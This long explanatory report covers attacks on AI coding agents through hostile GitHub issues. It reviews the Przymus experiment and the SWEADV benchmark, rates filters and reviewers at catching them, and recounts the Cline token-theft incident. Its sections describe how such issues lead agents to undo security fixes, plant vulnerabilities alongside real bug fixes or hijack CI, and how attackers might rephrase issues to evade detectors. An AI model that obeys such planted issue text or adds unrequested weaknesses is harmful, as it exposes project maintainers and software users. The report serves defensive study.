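The researchers tried two kinds of input filter. The first was ready-made safety models. Meta's Prompt Guard looks for prompt injection, while Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian look for harmful intent. For the second, the researchers asked each of two general OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, whether an issue looked suspicious. Each model answered once in free text and once in a fixed format.

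They also ran these OpenAI models on 100 real issues from the Requests project, to see how often they would flag honest reports.

| Filter | Hostile issues flagged, of 51 | Real issues flagged, of 100 | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, free text | 24 | 3 | $0.0027 |
| o4-mini, fixed format | 18 | 1 | $0.0028 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, free text | 12 | 34 | $0.0010 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fixed format | 10 | 2 | $0.0010 |
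| Granite Guardian | 5 | – | – |
| Prompt Guard, two versions | 3 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 0 | – | – |

The ready-made filters probably did badly because most of the reports contained little of what they are designed to detect. A typical prompt injection is meant to make a model abandon its task for another one, but in these reports the harmful change was the task itself. A request to remove a check from a program contains no threats or forbidden subjects, and whether it is dangerous depends on what the check does. When Llama Guard 3 flagged nothing, the researchers suspected a technical fault, so they ran it again on their own machine and got the same result.

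With free-text answers, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 34% of the real issues and 24% of the hostile ones, so its warnings did not indicate an attack. The o4-mini model did much better. Its only alarm in the fixed format was for a question about bypassing a security feature, which the researchers argued might deserve a second look anyway.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose a project receives 1,000 issues, ten of them hostile. At the rates in the table, o4-mini with free text would flag about five of the hostile issues and 30 of the honest ones. A maintainer would have to read all 35 to find the five hostile ones, and the other five hostile issues would go to the agent. The true false-alarm rate could be noticeably higher or lower than 3%, because the researchers measured it on only 100 issues from one project.

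Przymus and colleagues recommend the fixed format because it raises fewer false alarms, although it caught six fewer attacks than the free-text version. Another reason to prefer it is that it flagged all ten CI attacks, while the free-text version missed two. An input filter is especially valuable against these attacks because it works before any of the agent's code runs.

### CodeQL and Copilot

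CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches. It searches for known kinds of fault, and a program with a protection removed may not match any of them. CodeQL may still help catch accidental faults, but a clean scan gave no evidence that a patch was free of these attacks.

Copilot's comments mentioned security for 30 patches. These comments appeared in the high-confidence part of the review for only one patch, were attached to the changed files for 15, and were hidden for low confidence for 17. Some patches had more than one kind. GitHub displays the first two kinds automatically. The counts for each type of attack imply that a reviewer who didn't open the hidden comments would have seen no security warning for 14 or 15 of the 30 patches.

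The best input filter caught 24 of the 51 attacks and Copilot caught another 11, for a total of 35, or 69%. (The paper's text gives nine for Copilot, but its results table gives 11.) Using all the input filters raised the total only to 37 and would have added GPT-4.1 mini's many false alarms.

Of the 16 attacks that got past both the best filter and Copilot, nine only wasted effort, two were attempts to add a weakness, and five were attempts to undo a security fix. Some of the last seven may have failed anyway, since five of the patches produced for attacks of these two kinds did not do what the attacker wanted. At least four of the attempts to undo a fix must have both succeeded and gone unnoticed.

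The researchers count an attack as blocked if Copilot made a comment about security, but someone still has to read the comment, understand it and act on it to stop the merge. The researchers also didn't measure how often Copilot makes such comments on honest patches. If these false alarms are common, reviewers will learn to skip the comments. The 69% therefore applies to a project whose maintainers take every warning seriously, including the hidden ones.

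Copilot commented on all ten CI attacks, but even a correct warning may come too late, because a project that runs CI as soon as a pull request opens would already have run the harmful code. By default, GitHub holds back CI for its own agent's pull requests until a person allows it, which prevents this if that person reads the patch first.

### The cost per report

The researchers estimated that an average hostile report cost $0.0003 to write, based on the price of running Devstral, a small open-weight model. Filtering an issue with o4-mini cost about nine times as much, and SWE-agent's repair cost about 3,000 times as much.

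| Step | Who pays | Cost per report | Cost of 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | Attacker | $0.0003 | $0.30 |
| Filtering with o4-mini | Project | $0.0027 | $2.70 |
| Repair by SWE-agent | Project | $0.87 | $870 |

Przymus and colleagues conclude that the costs favour the attacker. This is true of the repair, but the filter saves the project much more than it costs. If it stopped 47% of 1,000 hostile reports, the agent would work on only the other 530, at a cost of about $460. The project would spend $2.70 on filtering and save roughly $410 in repair costs. The filter would pay for itself even if it stopped only one report in 325.

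Most of the cost of filtering is the time people spend on its mistakes. If a maintainer's time is worth $60 an hour and each false alarm takes five minutes to clear up, three false alarms in 100 honest issues would cost $15, compared with 27 cents for running the filter. At the same rate, the review time that Toub reported would cost $30 to $60 per pull request, compared with 87 cents for the repair.

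The attacker's cost figures are incomplete too, because they leave out the work of developing the attacks, choosing targets and obtaining accounts. This matters little for someone who sends thousands of reports, because the work is spread over all of them.

The ratio of 3,000 to one matters most for that kind of flood. A cost of $10 per report would hardly deter an attacker who wants a weakness in one widely used library, because a single success is enough. A project can limit the damage from a flood fairly easily. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a repository with agents, describes a setting that caps how often a workflow can run in a given period, but a few careful reports would stay below any reasonable cap.

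### Limits of the experiment

Fifty-one reports are enough to show that the attacks work, but too few for precise rates. Many of the reports are variations on the same idea, because the researchers developed the attack patterns on Django and then reused them on all five projects. They also tested only one agent with one model.

The tools have also changed. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. GitHub announced in March 2026, in *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*, that Copilot's reviewer could now look up related code elsewhere in the project. This might help it understand why a protection is there, although the announcement includes no test on hostile patches. The detection rates therefore describe the tools as they were in 2025. The problem has outlasted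 that year's models, and Trad, Chen and colleagues have since studied the same kind of outsider with a larger benchmark of 750 hostile issues in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Real attackers could also do better than the researchers. Someone whose report is flagged can rephrase it and try again, or split an attack into steps that each look harmless.

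The experiment did not involve a maintainer, and Przymus and colleagues believe that careful people would have stopped most of the attacks. An experienced developer and a security specialist read all the issues and at first found them plausible and worth acting on. On closer inspection, they thought that the CI attacks and the attempts to add a weakness should have alarmed anyone with some knowledge of security, and that the requests for unrelated work obviously didn't suit the projects. The pointless changes and the reversals of security fixes were harder to recognise.

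These readers were looking for attacks, which makes the task much easier. A maintainer with a long list of issues, nearly all of them honest, may only glance at each one. A better test would mix a few hostile reports into ordinary ones and give maintainers their usual amount of time.

The reversals are the most worrying group because both people and software had trouble with them. The filter and Copilot together missed five of the 14. Security fixes sometimes break legitimate uses of a program, so some complaints about them are valid. To tell a false complaint from a real one, a reviewer needs to know why the project added the protection and what would happen without it. The issue and the patch may not include that information.

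### Filtering issues by their author

A project can also filter what its agent reads by author. Przymus and colleagues mention restricting repairs to reports from trusted contributors, and GitHub has built a version of this into Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents within GitHub Actions. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls filtering by content a "cat-and-mouse game", because attackers keep rephrasing and stricter settings catch more honest users.

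Integrity filtering instead gives each issue or comment a level of trust. Merged code ranks highest, followed by anything written by the project's owners, members and collaborators, then text from other contributors, and finally text from people with no history on the project. The agent never receives text below the level the maintainers choose. On public repositories, the default setting excludes outsiders' issues until a maintainer approves them with a label or, if the project has turned this on, a thumbs-up.

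With this default, none of the 51 reports would have reached the agent on its own, however well the attacker had written it. But reports from honest outsiders would have waited too, and these may be most of the bug reports on a public project. Someone has to go through them, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save. The protection also depends on how carefully that person reads, because all 51 reports looked plausible at first glance.

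GitHub recommends dividing the work between two agents. One reads new issues, including those from outsiders, but can only label them and comment. The other changes code and sees only approved text. A hostile report could mislead the first agent, but the worst direct result would be a wrong label or a silly comment, as long as only people can apply the labels that mark text as approved.

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, because everything posted from that account counts as trusted. A similar problem could arise without an attacker. At Bashi AI, agents approved pull requests through an engineer's account, and an agent with that kind of access could presumably approve issues too.

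### Isolation

Isolation limits what the agent and its code can do while they run. Przymus and colleagues recommend assuming that some issues will be hostile, and running repairs and tests in a closed environment with capped resources and as few permissions as possible. For example, their own limit of $2 per issue capped what the agent could spend, even on a report designed to keep it busy.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows does this. The agent runs in a container, a sealed-off environment, without access to passwords or keys. Contacting the language model requires a key, so a separate program holds it and forwards the agent's requests. A firewall controls the agent's other connections.

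The agent can't write to GitHub directly either. It can only propose actions, which the system stores until the agent finishes and then checks against fixed rules. The system discards any kind of action that the project hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets from the text. It logs activity at each boundary so maintainers can reconstruct what happened.

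These restrictions make the agent less useful. It needs compilers, scripts and the project's code, but every tool or website it can reach is another possible way out. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent read most of the machine's files but not change them, and hides selected parts.

Isolation is the strongest defence against the ten CI attacks, as long as it also covers the machine that tests the patch. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, warns about AI assistants that sort issues in workflows with access to secrets. The coding tool Cline had an incident of this kind. But isolation does not stop the 28 attempts to add a weakness or undo a fix, because those patches cause harm only after someone merges them and users install the program.

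### Provenance and project rules

Patch provenance is a record of where a patch came from. Przymus and colleagues want it to include the issue that started the work, the agent that wrote the patch, and the results of each filter and test. The commit records described in GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) already cover part of this, but in an attack through an issue, they would name the maintainer who assigned the issue. An investigator would still have to go back to the issue to find the attacker who filed it.

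Standards for such records include SLSA, a set of levels for how well a project can prove where its software came from, which now has a track for source code. In July 2026 the TODO Group (2026), an association of companies' open-source offices, described a demonstration that recorded how an AI-assisted change was made and which people approved it. Projects could set the number of approvals needed, and nobody could merge their own work. The record stayed with the code when it moved to another site.

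A provenance record helps after someone discovers a bad patch, because the maintainers can then look for every other patch that began with the same reporter or passed the same faulty filter. It wouldn't have stopped any of the 51 patches, and an attacker who uses a new account for each report makes the search by reporter harder. Most of the work is in setting up the records and keeping them complete, since a gap is most likely to be discovered during an investigation.

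Przymus and colleagues also suggest giving the agent project-specific rules, such as never undoing a security fix or changing the code that handles logins. A project could put these rules in the agent's instructions or check finished patches against them. A separate check is safer, because a persuasive issue might lead the agent to ignore its instructions. Such rules would target the group of hostile reports that people and software found hardest to recognise, but the researchers didn't test them. They would also stop the agent from correcting a faulty security fix, so a person would have to handle those cases.

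Presenting warnings better would take a project almost no effort. The researchers urged GitHub to make Copilot's hidden and vague comments clearer, and GitHub (2026) added labels of high, medium or low severity in May. The labels rank how serious a problem is, not how sure Copilot is that it exists. In this experiment, reviewers would have had to open a hidden comment to see a serious problem that Copilot doubted.

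## Patches that fix the bug but add a vulnerability

In many of the 51 hostile reports, the harmful change was the whole task, so a maintainer who understood the request could refuse it. An attacker can instead add a harmful request to the report of a real bug. If the agent acts on both, its patch fixes the bug and passes the tests but also adds a vulnerability. In a large test of such attacks that Trad and colleagues published in September 2026, 51.7% of attempts succeeded, on average across three models.

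### The SWEADV benchmark

Trad and colleagues picked 150 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and prepared five hostile versions of each issue, one for each weakness in the table. They called the resulting 750 issues SWEADV.

| Weakness | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Command execution | Run their own commands on the machine |
| Unsafe deserialization | Take control through stored data that the program loads without checking |
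| Path traversal | Reach files outside the folder the program is meant to use |
| Denial of service | Tie the program up with very slow work |
| Weak hashing | Work out sensitive data that an outdated method has scrambled |

As in the experiment with 51 reports, the attacker can only write issues. The researchers gave all 750 issues to mini-SWE-agent, running in turn on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. A program then checked whether each patch contained the intended weakness and whether the repaired code used it. The researchers also ran the patched programs in a sealed environment to confirm that the weakness worked.

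One of the issues is based on the Astropy bug in nested models. The agent's patch fixed the bug and passed the tests, but it also let anyone who controlled a particular setting run commands on the computer.

### Fix rate, injection rate and attack success rate

Trad and colleagues report three rates, each as a share of all attempts:

- the fix rate counts patches that pass SWE-bench's tests;
- the injection rate counts patches that contain the intended weakness in working form;
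- the attack success rate counts patches that do both.

Suppose an agent writes one patch for each of ten hostile issues. Six patches pass the tests and eight contain the weakness, so the fix rate is 60% and the injection rate is 80%. The attack success rate is the share of patches that do both. At most six can do both, because only six pass the tests, and at least four must, because only two lack the weakness. If passing the tests were unrelated to containing the weakness, about five patches would do both (60% of eight).

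The next table compares that last kind of estimate with the real results.

| Model | Fix rate, honest issues | Fix rate, hostile issues | Injection rate | Hostile fix rate × injection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.9% | 48.5% |

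The last two columns nearly match, so patches with the weakness passed the tests about as often as patches without it. For GPT-5-Mini, 82% of all patches and 83% of those that passed contained the weakness. Passing the tests was therefore almost no evidence that a patch was safe from these attacks.

On average, 22% of attack attempts failed because the patch did not contain the weakness. Another 26% failed because the patch had the weakness but did not pass the tests, which usually means the agent had not fixed the bug. An agent that included the weakness as often but fixed 97% of the bugs, as the best models now do on SWE-bench Verified, would have an attack success rate of about 75%.

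The hostile additions did little to disrupt the repairs. GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs with them, and Trad and colleagues suggest that the extra technical detail helped. Success varied somewhat by weakness, from 40.0% for path traversal with DeepSeek-R to 64.0% for weak hashing with MiniMax-M2.5.

Earlier studies had found the same problem. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, reported success rates of up to 91% for their SWExploit attacks, but they counted only patches that passed the tests, so the figure isn't comparable with 51.7%. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, which calls such patches "functionally correct yet vulnerable" (FCV), found that all 12 agent-model combinations it tested could produce them.

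### What a successful attack would achieve

Trad and colleagues conclude that autonomous repair agents can't yet be trusted in production. Their results support a narrower claim, that a project shouldn't merge an agent's patch just because it passes the tests. SWE-bench's tests weren't written to check security, and a project that also ran a security review might stop many of the vulnerable patches.

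It is also unclear how much harm the patches would do. In SWEADV, an attacker normally triggers the harmful behaviour through an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Outsiders seldom control these settings on somebody else's computer, and anyone who does can often run commands there already. Many of the weaknesses would therefore help only attackers who already had some access or who used a service that lets customers set such variables. There are exceptions, such as a patch that exposed information about secrets already stored in environment variables without an attacker having to set anything.

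The 51.7% measures how often an agent adds working but unsafe code to a successful repair when an issue leads it to, not how often an outsider could then break into the program. An attacker would prefer a weakness they could reach through ordinary input, such as a web request. Agents might add such weaknesses less readily, or the tests might catch more of them.

Trad and colleagues also kept an issue only if a trial agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, had added the weakness when given that issue. The success rate therefore covers only attacks that had already worked once, and untested attacks would probably succeed less often. This choice is reasonable for a security test, because real attackers could also test their issues first on their own copy of a public project.

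None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026. Trad and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger but still older model, on the 206 issues where the attack had worked against all three. It fixed the bug in 98.1% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 85.4%. Trad and colleagues suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely.

The follow-up doesn't support that suggestion. The researchers chose the 206 issues because the attacks had worked on every other model, so Opus 4.5 did slightly better than the weaker models on them. They didn't test it on the other 544. Even if it had resisted the attacks on all of those, the attacks would have succeeded on 23% of the full set, so greater coding skill was not enough to protect it. How the newest models would do on SWEADV remains unknown.

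### Detectors and their accuracy

Trad and colleagues tried to detect the attacks both before the agent started work and after it had written a patch. For the first check, they had a language model read the issue and decide whether it was hostile. Four models averaged 44.5% accuracy with a simple instruction and 62.3% when the instruction listed warning signs.

After the repair, two static analysis tools, Semgrep and Bandit, averaged 39.4%. Language models averaged 55.4% when they read the patch and the tools' findings, and 65.9% when they also read the issue. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8% with the patch, the findings and the issue.

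Accuracy here is the share of all verdicts that were right, so it depends heavily on the mix of cases. SWEADV has 750 hostile issues and 150 honest originals. A detector that called every issue hostile would be 83% accurate, above the 62.3% average, but it would be useless because it would also flag every honest issue. A maintainer needs to know how many hostile issues the detector catches and how many honest ones it flags by mistake.

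Trad and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but their other figures allow an estimate. Besides accuracy, they give F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right. If the models judged all 900 issues, the averages for the detector that reads issues work out as follows:

```
errors       = (1 - 0.623) × 900 = 339
F1           = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + errors) = 0.709
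caught       = 413 of 750 hostile issues, or 55%
missed       = 750 - 413 = 337
false alarms = 339 - 337 = 2 or 3 of 150 honest issues, or about 2%
```

The same calculation for Semgrep matches the share of vulnerable patches that Trad and colleagues report it flagged, which was between 31.6% and 39.6% depending on the repair model. This suggests that the assumption about the mix is right. The last two columns of the next table are estimates of this kind, averaged over the tools or models. For the three checks on patches, the estimates cover only patches that passed the tests.

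| What the detector examines | Accuracy | Hostile cases caught | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue, read by a language model | 62.3% | about 55% | about 2% |
| Patch, checked by static analysis | 39.4% | about 24% | almost none |
| Patch, read by a language model | 55.4% | about 45% | about 5% |
| Issue and patch, read by a language model | 65.9% | about 58% | about 2% |

Static analysis had the lowest accuracy, but its warnings were nearly always right. It did best on command execution and unsafe deserialization, which often involve functions known to be dangerous. CodeQL had flagged none of the patches from the 51 reports, but many of those patches removed a protection instead of adding unsafe code.

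To find out why the combined detectors missed attacks, Trad and colleagues sampled 600 misses, used GPT-5.4 to sort the detectors' explanations, and checked some by hand. In 359 cases, the detector had treated the harmful addition as part of an ordinary repair or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an open statement of bad intent, which attackers have no reason to include, and found none. A reviewer would do better to ask whether the reported bug requires each part of the patch, because an unnecessary addition needs explaining whatever its author intended.

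A detector that works well against known attacks may not work as well against new ones. The combined detector using Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 98.1% accurate on an older set of attacks but 75.8% accurate on SWEADV.

### If one issue in a thousand is hostile

Most of SWEADV's issues are hostile, but on a real project nearly all would be honest. Suppose a company's repair agents receive 100,000 issues, of which one in a thousand is hostile, and a language model screens them first. At the estimated rates of 55% and 2%, the results would be:

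| | Issues | Flagged | Passed to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,053 | 97,947 |

Only one in 37 flagged issues (2.7%) would be hostile. The detector would now be 98% accurate without having improved, and a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

The 2% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 150 benign issues. The four models each seem to have raised between about one and five false alarms on them. At those rates, from one in 14 to one in 60 flagged issues would be malicious.

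Screening could still be worth the effort. At SWEADV's average success rate, the 100 hostile issues would lead to about 52 vulnerable patches that pass the tests. Screening would let 45 of those issues through, reducing the number of vulnerable patches to about 23. If a person needed five minutes to clear each false alarm, preventing the other 29 or so would take about 170 hours, or six hours per patch. That is little time for a company whose software runs in banks, but a volunteer project may not have it.

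The calculation assumes that the person recognises every hostile issue the detector flags. This is optimistic when 36 of every 37 flagged issues are genuine, especially since expert readers at first found all 51 earlier reports plausible.

### Vulnerabilities from honest issues

An agent can also add a vulnerability without being asked to. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such vulnerabilities in patches for ordinary SWE-bench issues. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on the affected files before and after each patch, and kept only files in which at least two tools reported new problems. One researcher then reviewed each finding and discarded false alarms, as well as faults in test files and temporary scripts.

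The table covers the 2,294 issues in the full benchmark. The two models listed as working alone received the files the developers had changed and wrote patches without an agent's tools.

| Who wrote the patches | Issues with a confirmed new vulnerability | Share of 2,294 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The projects' developers | 2 | 0.09% | 2 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 0.09% | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 0.13% | 3 |
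| GPT-5.4 nano alone | 3 | 0.13% | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 0.17% | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 alone | 8 | 0.35% | 9 |
| OpenHands | 11 | 0.48% | 44 |

These counts are too small to rank most of the systems, or to show that they did worse than the developers. The clearest difference comes from a larger run on more than 21,000 issues, where Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, added 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' fixes. In one case, the task was to strengthen the protection of stored passwords, but Llama wrote a method that was weaker than the one the project already had.

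OpenHands has the highest count largely because three issues account for 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities. Its patch for one of these issues was more than 500,000 lines long. Its vulnerable patches changed 344 files on average, compared with 11 for all its patches. A limit on patch size would have sent the largest ones to a human reviewer, but it would not catch small unsafe changes.

Another OpenHands patch dealt with a Django bug that produced invalid database queries. Django's developers fixed it by removing an unwanted sorting instruction. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's usual safeguards and assembled the query by hand, so hostile text in a field name could have altered the database command. The researchers assumed that an attacker could control any input to the function, but field names normally come from a program's own developers. As with SWEADV's environment variables, a real attacker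 might have had no way to use the weakness.

The search will also have missed some vulnerabilities. Bandit caught only about one in nine of SWEADV's vulnerable patches, so a rule that two tools must agree could easily miss most such weaknesses. Even if it missed nine in ten, the true share of vulnerable patches would be about 5% for OpenHands and under 2% for SWE-agent. Those shares include patches that failed the tests, and they are still far below the 51.7% for hostile issues. An honest bug report rarely leads an agent to add a vulnerability of the kinds these tools can find.

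An earlier study, *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024), found no vulnerabilities in agents' patches for GitHub issues. It also found none in the developers' patches or the original files, so its check may not have been sensitive enough.

Sajadi and colleagues also looked for features of the issues that might predict vulnerable patches. Of the issues that led Llama to write vulnerable code, 47.4% included a code example, compared with 58.6% of all issues. The link was weak, and several agents added vulnerabilities even when the report was complete, so better bug reports alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

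### Vulnerabilities in real pull requests

Studies of agents' real pull requests also suggest that most leave security unchanged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared agents' work with people's and found no class of weakness that was clearly more common in the agents' code overall. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. People may give agents less sensitive work, so the lower rate doesn't prove that agents are more careful.

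*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no discussion and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. Some of these may still have added a vulnerability, because a patch that removes one and adds another also causes no net change.

Maintainers have accepted some agent pull requests with weaknesses that a static analysis tool could have found. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep on agents' security-related pull requests. Semgrep flagged 29 instances of path traversal in Codex's accepted pull requests and no weaknesses in its rejected ones. Some of the 29 may be false alarms, but the results don't suggest that maintainers were rejecting Codex's work for the weaknesses Semgrep detects.

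Some of these faults reach users. According to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Georgia Tech researchers traced at least 35 vulnerabilities published in March 2026 to AI-generated code, up from six in January. The amount of AI-written code was also growing, so the increase doesn't show that the code had become less safe.

### When the task itself is sensitive

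Most SWE-bench issues have little to do with security, which helps explain the low rates in Sajadi and colleagues' study. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later fixed. They removed each feature from its project and asked agents to write it again, describing what it should do but not mentioning the security risk. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether the old vulnerability had returned.

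SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were insecure. In one task, the agent wrote a version of Django's password-checking function that returned early if the account had no usable password. The difference in response time could help an attacker find out which usernames exist.

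These figures don't apply to ordinary repairs. Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had already implemented insecurely, so the original programmers would have scored zero on security. The requests were also for new features, not bug fixes. But the figures show what can happen when an agent works on code where a natural solution is unsafe and the request doesn't mention the risk.

Telling the agent which kind of weakness to avoid helped only a little. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked at all fell slightly.

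Newer models write secure code more often. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports results from the security company Endor Labs, which ran Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks based on SusVibes. The model wrote working code for 87.2% of tasks and working, secure code for 37.4%, so about 57% of its working solutions were insecure, down from 79%. But because the model solved far more tasks, the share of all tasks that ended in working but insecure code changed little, at 50%, up from 45%. Endor Labs sells security tools and benefits from concern about such code, but its result agrees with the academic study's finding that working code is often insecure on these tasks.

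### Copying unsafe code from the same project

Agents sometimes reproduce vulnerabilities from a project's existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. In these languages, a missing check can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The agent had to fill in missing code at the site of a known vulnerability. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety checks.

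An answer counted as secure if the program compiled and an input known to trigger the old fault no longer triggered it. On average, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell the most, from 91% to 42%. Instructions to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap but did not close it for any model.

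The study is small, and the researchers chose places where a mistake would be dangerous. But the comparison is well controlled because the task stayed the same. The study also suggests that if a project merges an unsafe patch, whether from a hostile issue or an honest mistake, an agent working on an unrelated issue may later copy it. Sun and colleagues warn that the copying could repeat and grow, although they tested only a single step.

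When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the models identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In a separate conversation about why they had written the code that way, the models' explanation in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. The models rarely included a warning without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

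An automatic review might therefore catch many accidental faults before a person sees the patch, and GitHub's agent already includes one. But Sun and colleagues asked the models only about code they knew was vulnerable, so they did not measure how often the models report bugs in sound code.

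## The Cline incident: issue text and an unauthorised release

A vulnerability in a patch does damage after someone merges the patch, so a reviewer has a chance to stop it. An agent that can run commands may do harm earlier, while it is reading an issue. In February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of the command-line program from Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent. An AI agent most likely gave them a way in while reading an issue. That agent only sorted issues and had written no patch.

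### The issue-sorting agent

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to triage new issues on GitHub. It used Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs the Claude model inside GitHub Actions. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run commands, edit files in its temporary environment and use the web.

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan described how the text of an issue could take control of this agent. He tested the weakness on a copy of the project, and Claude carried out the planted instructions every time.

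The sorting agent could only read Cline's repository and write on issues. But it shared a cache, a store of files that CI jobs save to make later jobs faster, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly job held tokens, secret codes that let software publish on Cline's behalf. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with the cache, use it to take over the nightly job, and steal the tokens.

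The tokens also gave more access than the nightly job needed. In the two stores that carried Cline's extension for code editors, a token allowed updates to everything from the same publisher. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for its test versions and ordinary releases. Anyone who stole the nightly tokens could therefore publish to all of Cline's users. The company had recently celebrated five million installs.

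### From the first report to the release

Khan reported the weakness privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, once by messaging its chief executive. After receiving no substantive reply, Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. It later told Khan that its slow response had been unacceptable.

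According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its staff had checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens and seen none active, but that page did not list the exposed token. On 10 February, someone who claimed to have working Cline tokens emailed Khan anonymously, and Khan forwarded the information to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

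At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm. The program itself was identical to the previous version, but installing the package also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), marked the unauthorised one as deprecated seven minutes later. It had been live for about eight hours. Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026) put the number of downloads at about 4,000.

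The advisory rates the severity low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith, writing for the security company StepSecurity, considered it dangerous to install without permission, since it can have wide access to a computer and keep running in the background. But a researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the package neither installed nor started OpenClaw's background service. The low rating seems fair for what happened, although the attacker could have used the same token to release software that stole passwords.

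Cline compared its releases from the whole period with its source code and found no other unauthorised versions. The editor extensions were unaffected, and the company reported that nobody had accessed users' data.

### How the token was stolen

The sorting agent was vulnerable, and someone published the release with a valid npm token. The public evidence does not establish how that person got the token.

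Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by an open-source cache-tampering tool that Khan had published. If these failures were part of the theft, Cline could have prevented it by acting on Khan's first report, which was already 30 days old. The anonymous email also suggests that someone had stolen tokens before Cline tried to replace them.

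None of this shows that the attack began with an issue. Khan called the entry route "unclear", though the sorting agent was the most obvious one. Cline explained what an attacker could have done but did not identify an issue used to do it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft. The evidence that someone tampered with the cache is stronger than the evidence that they reached it through the sorting agent.

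Some later accounts dropped this uncertainty. The Hacker News described the attack that Khan had warned about and added that "this is exactly what happened". LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeated another blog's headline, which also counted downloads as machines. Automated systems download packages too, and one machine can download the same package several times, so the number of affected developers may be well below 4,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* keeps the uncertainty, saying that the actor "reportedly" exploited the agent.

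The motive is also unknown. SafeDep thought the release looked like a demonstration, and several of LWN's readers suspected a joke.

### No pull request to review

Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule could not stop someone with a token from publishing directly to npm. The attacker did not need a pull request, so project tests, static analysis and GitHub's approval rules had nothing to check.

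In the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, even the attacks on CI required the agent to write a patch first. If the Cline attack did begin with an issue, the harm began with commands the agent ran while handling it, so carefully reviewing every patch would not have prevented the harm.

Microsoft (2026) described another attack in which a reviewer would have had a chance to intervene. On a copy of a large documentation project, someone posted an issue disguised as a feature request, and an AI agent added harmful code to one of the pages. The code would have stolen login data from the site's visitors, but only if a person or an automatic system had merged the agent's pull request. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which attacks worked.

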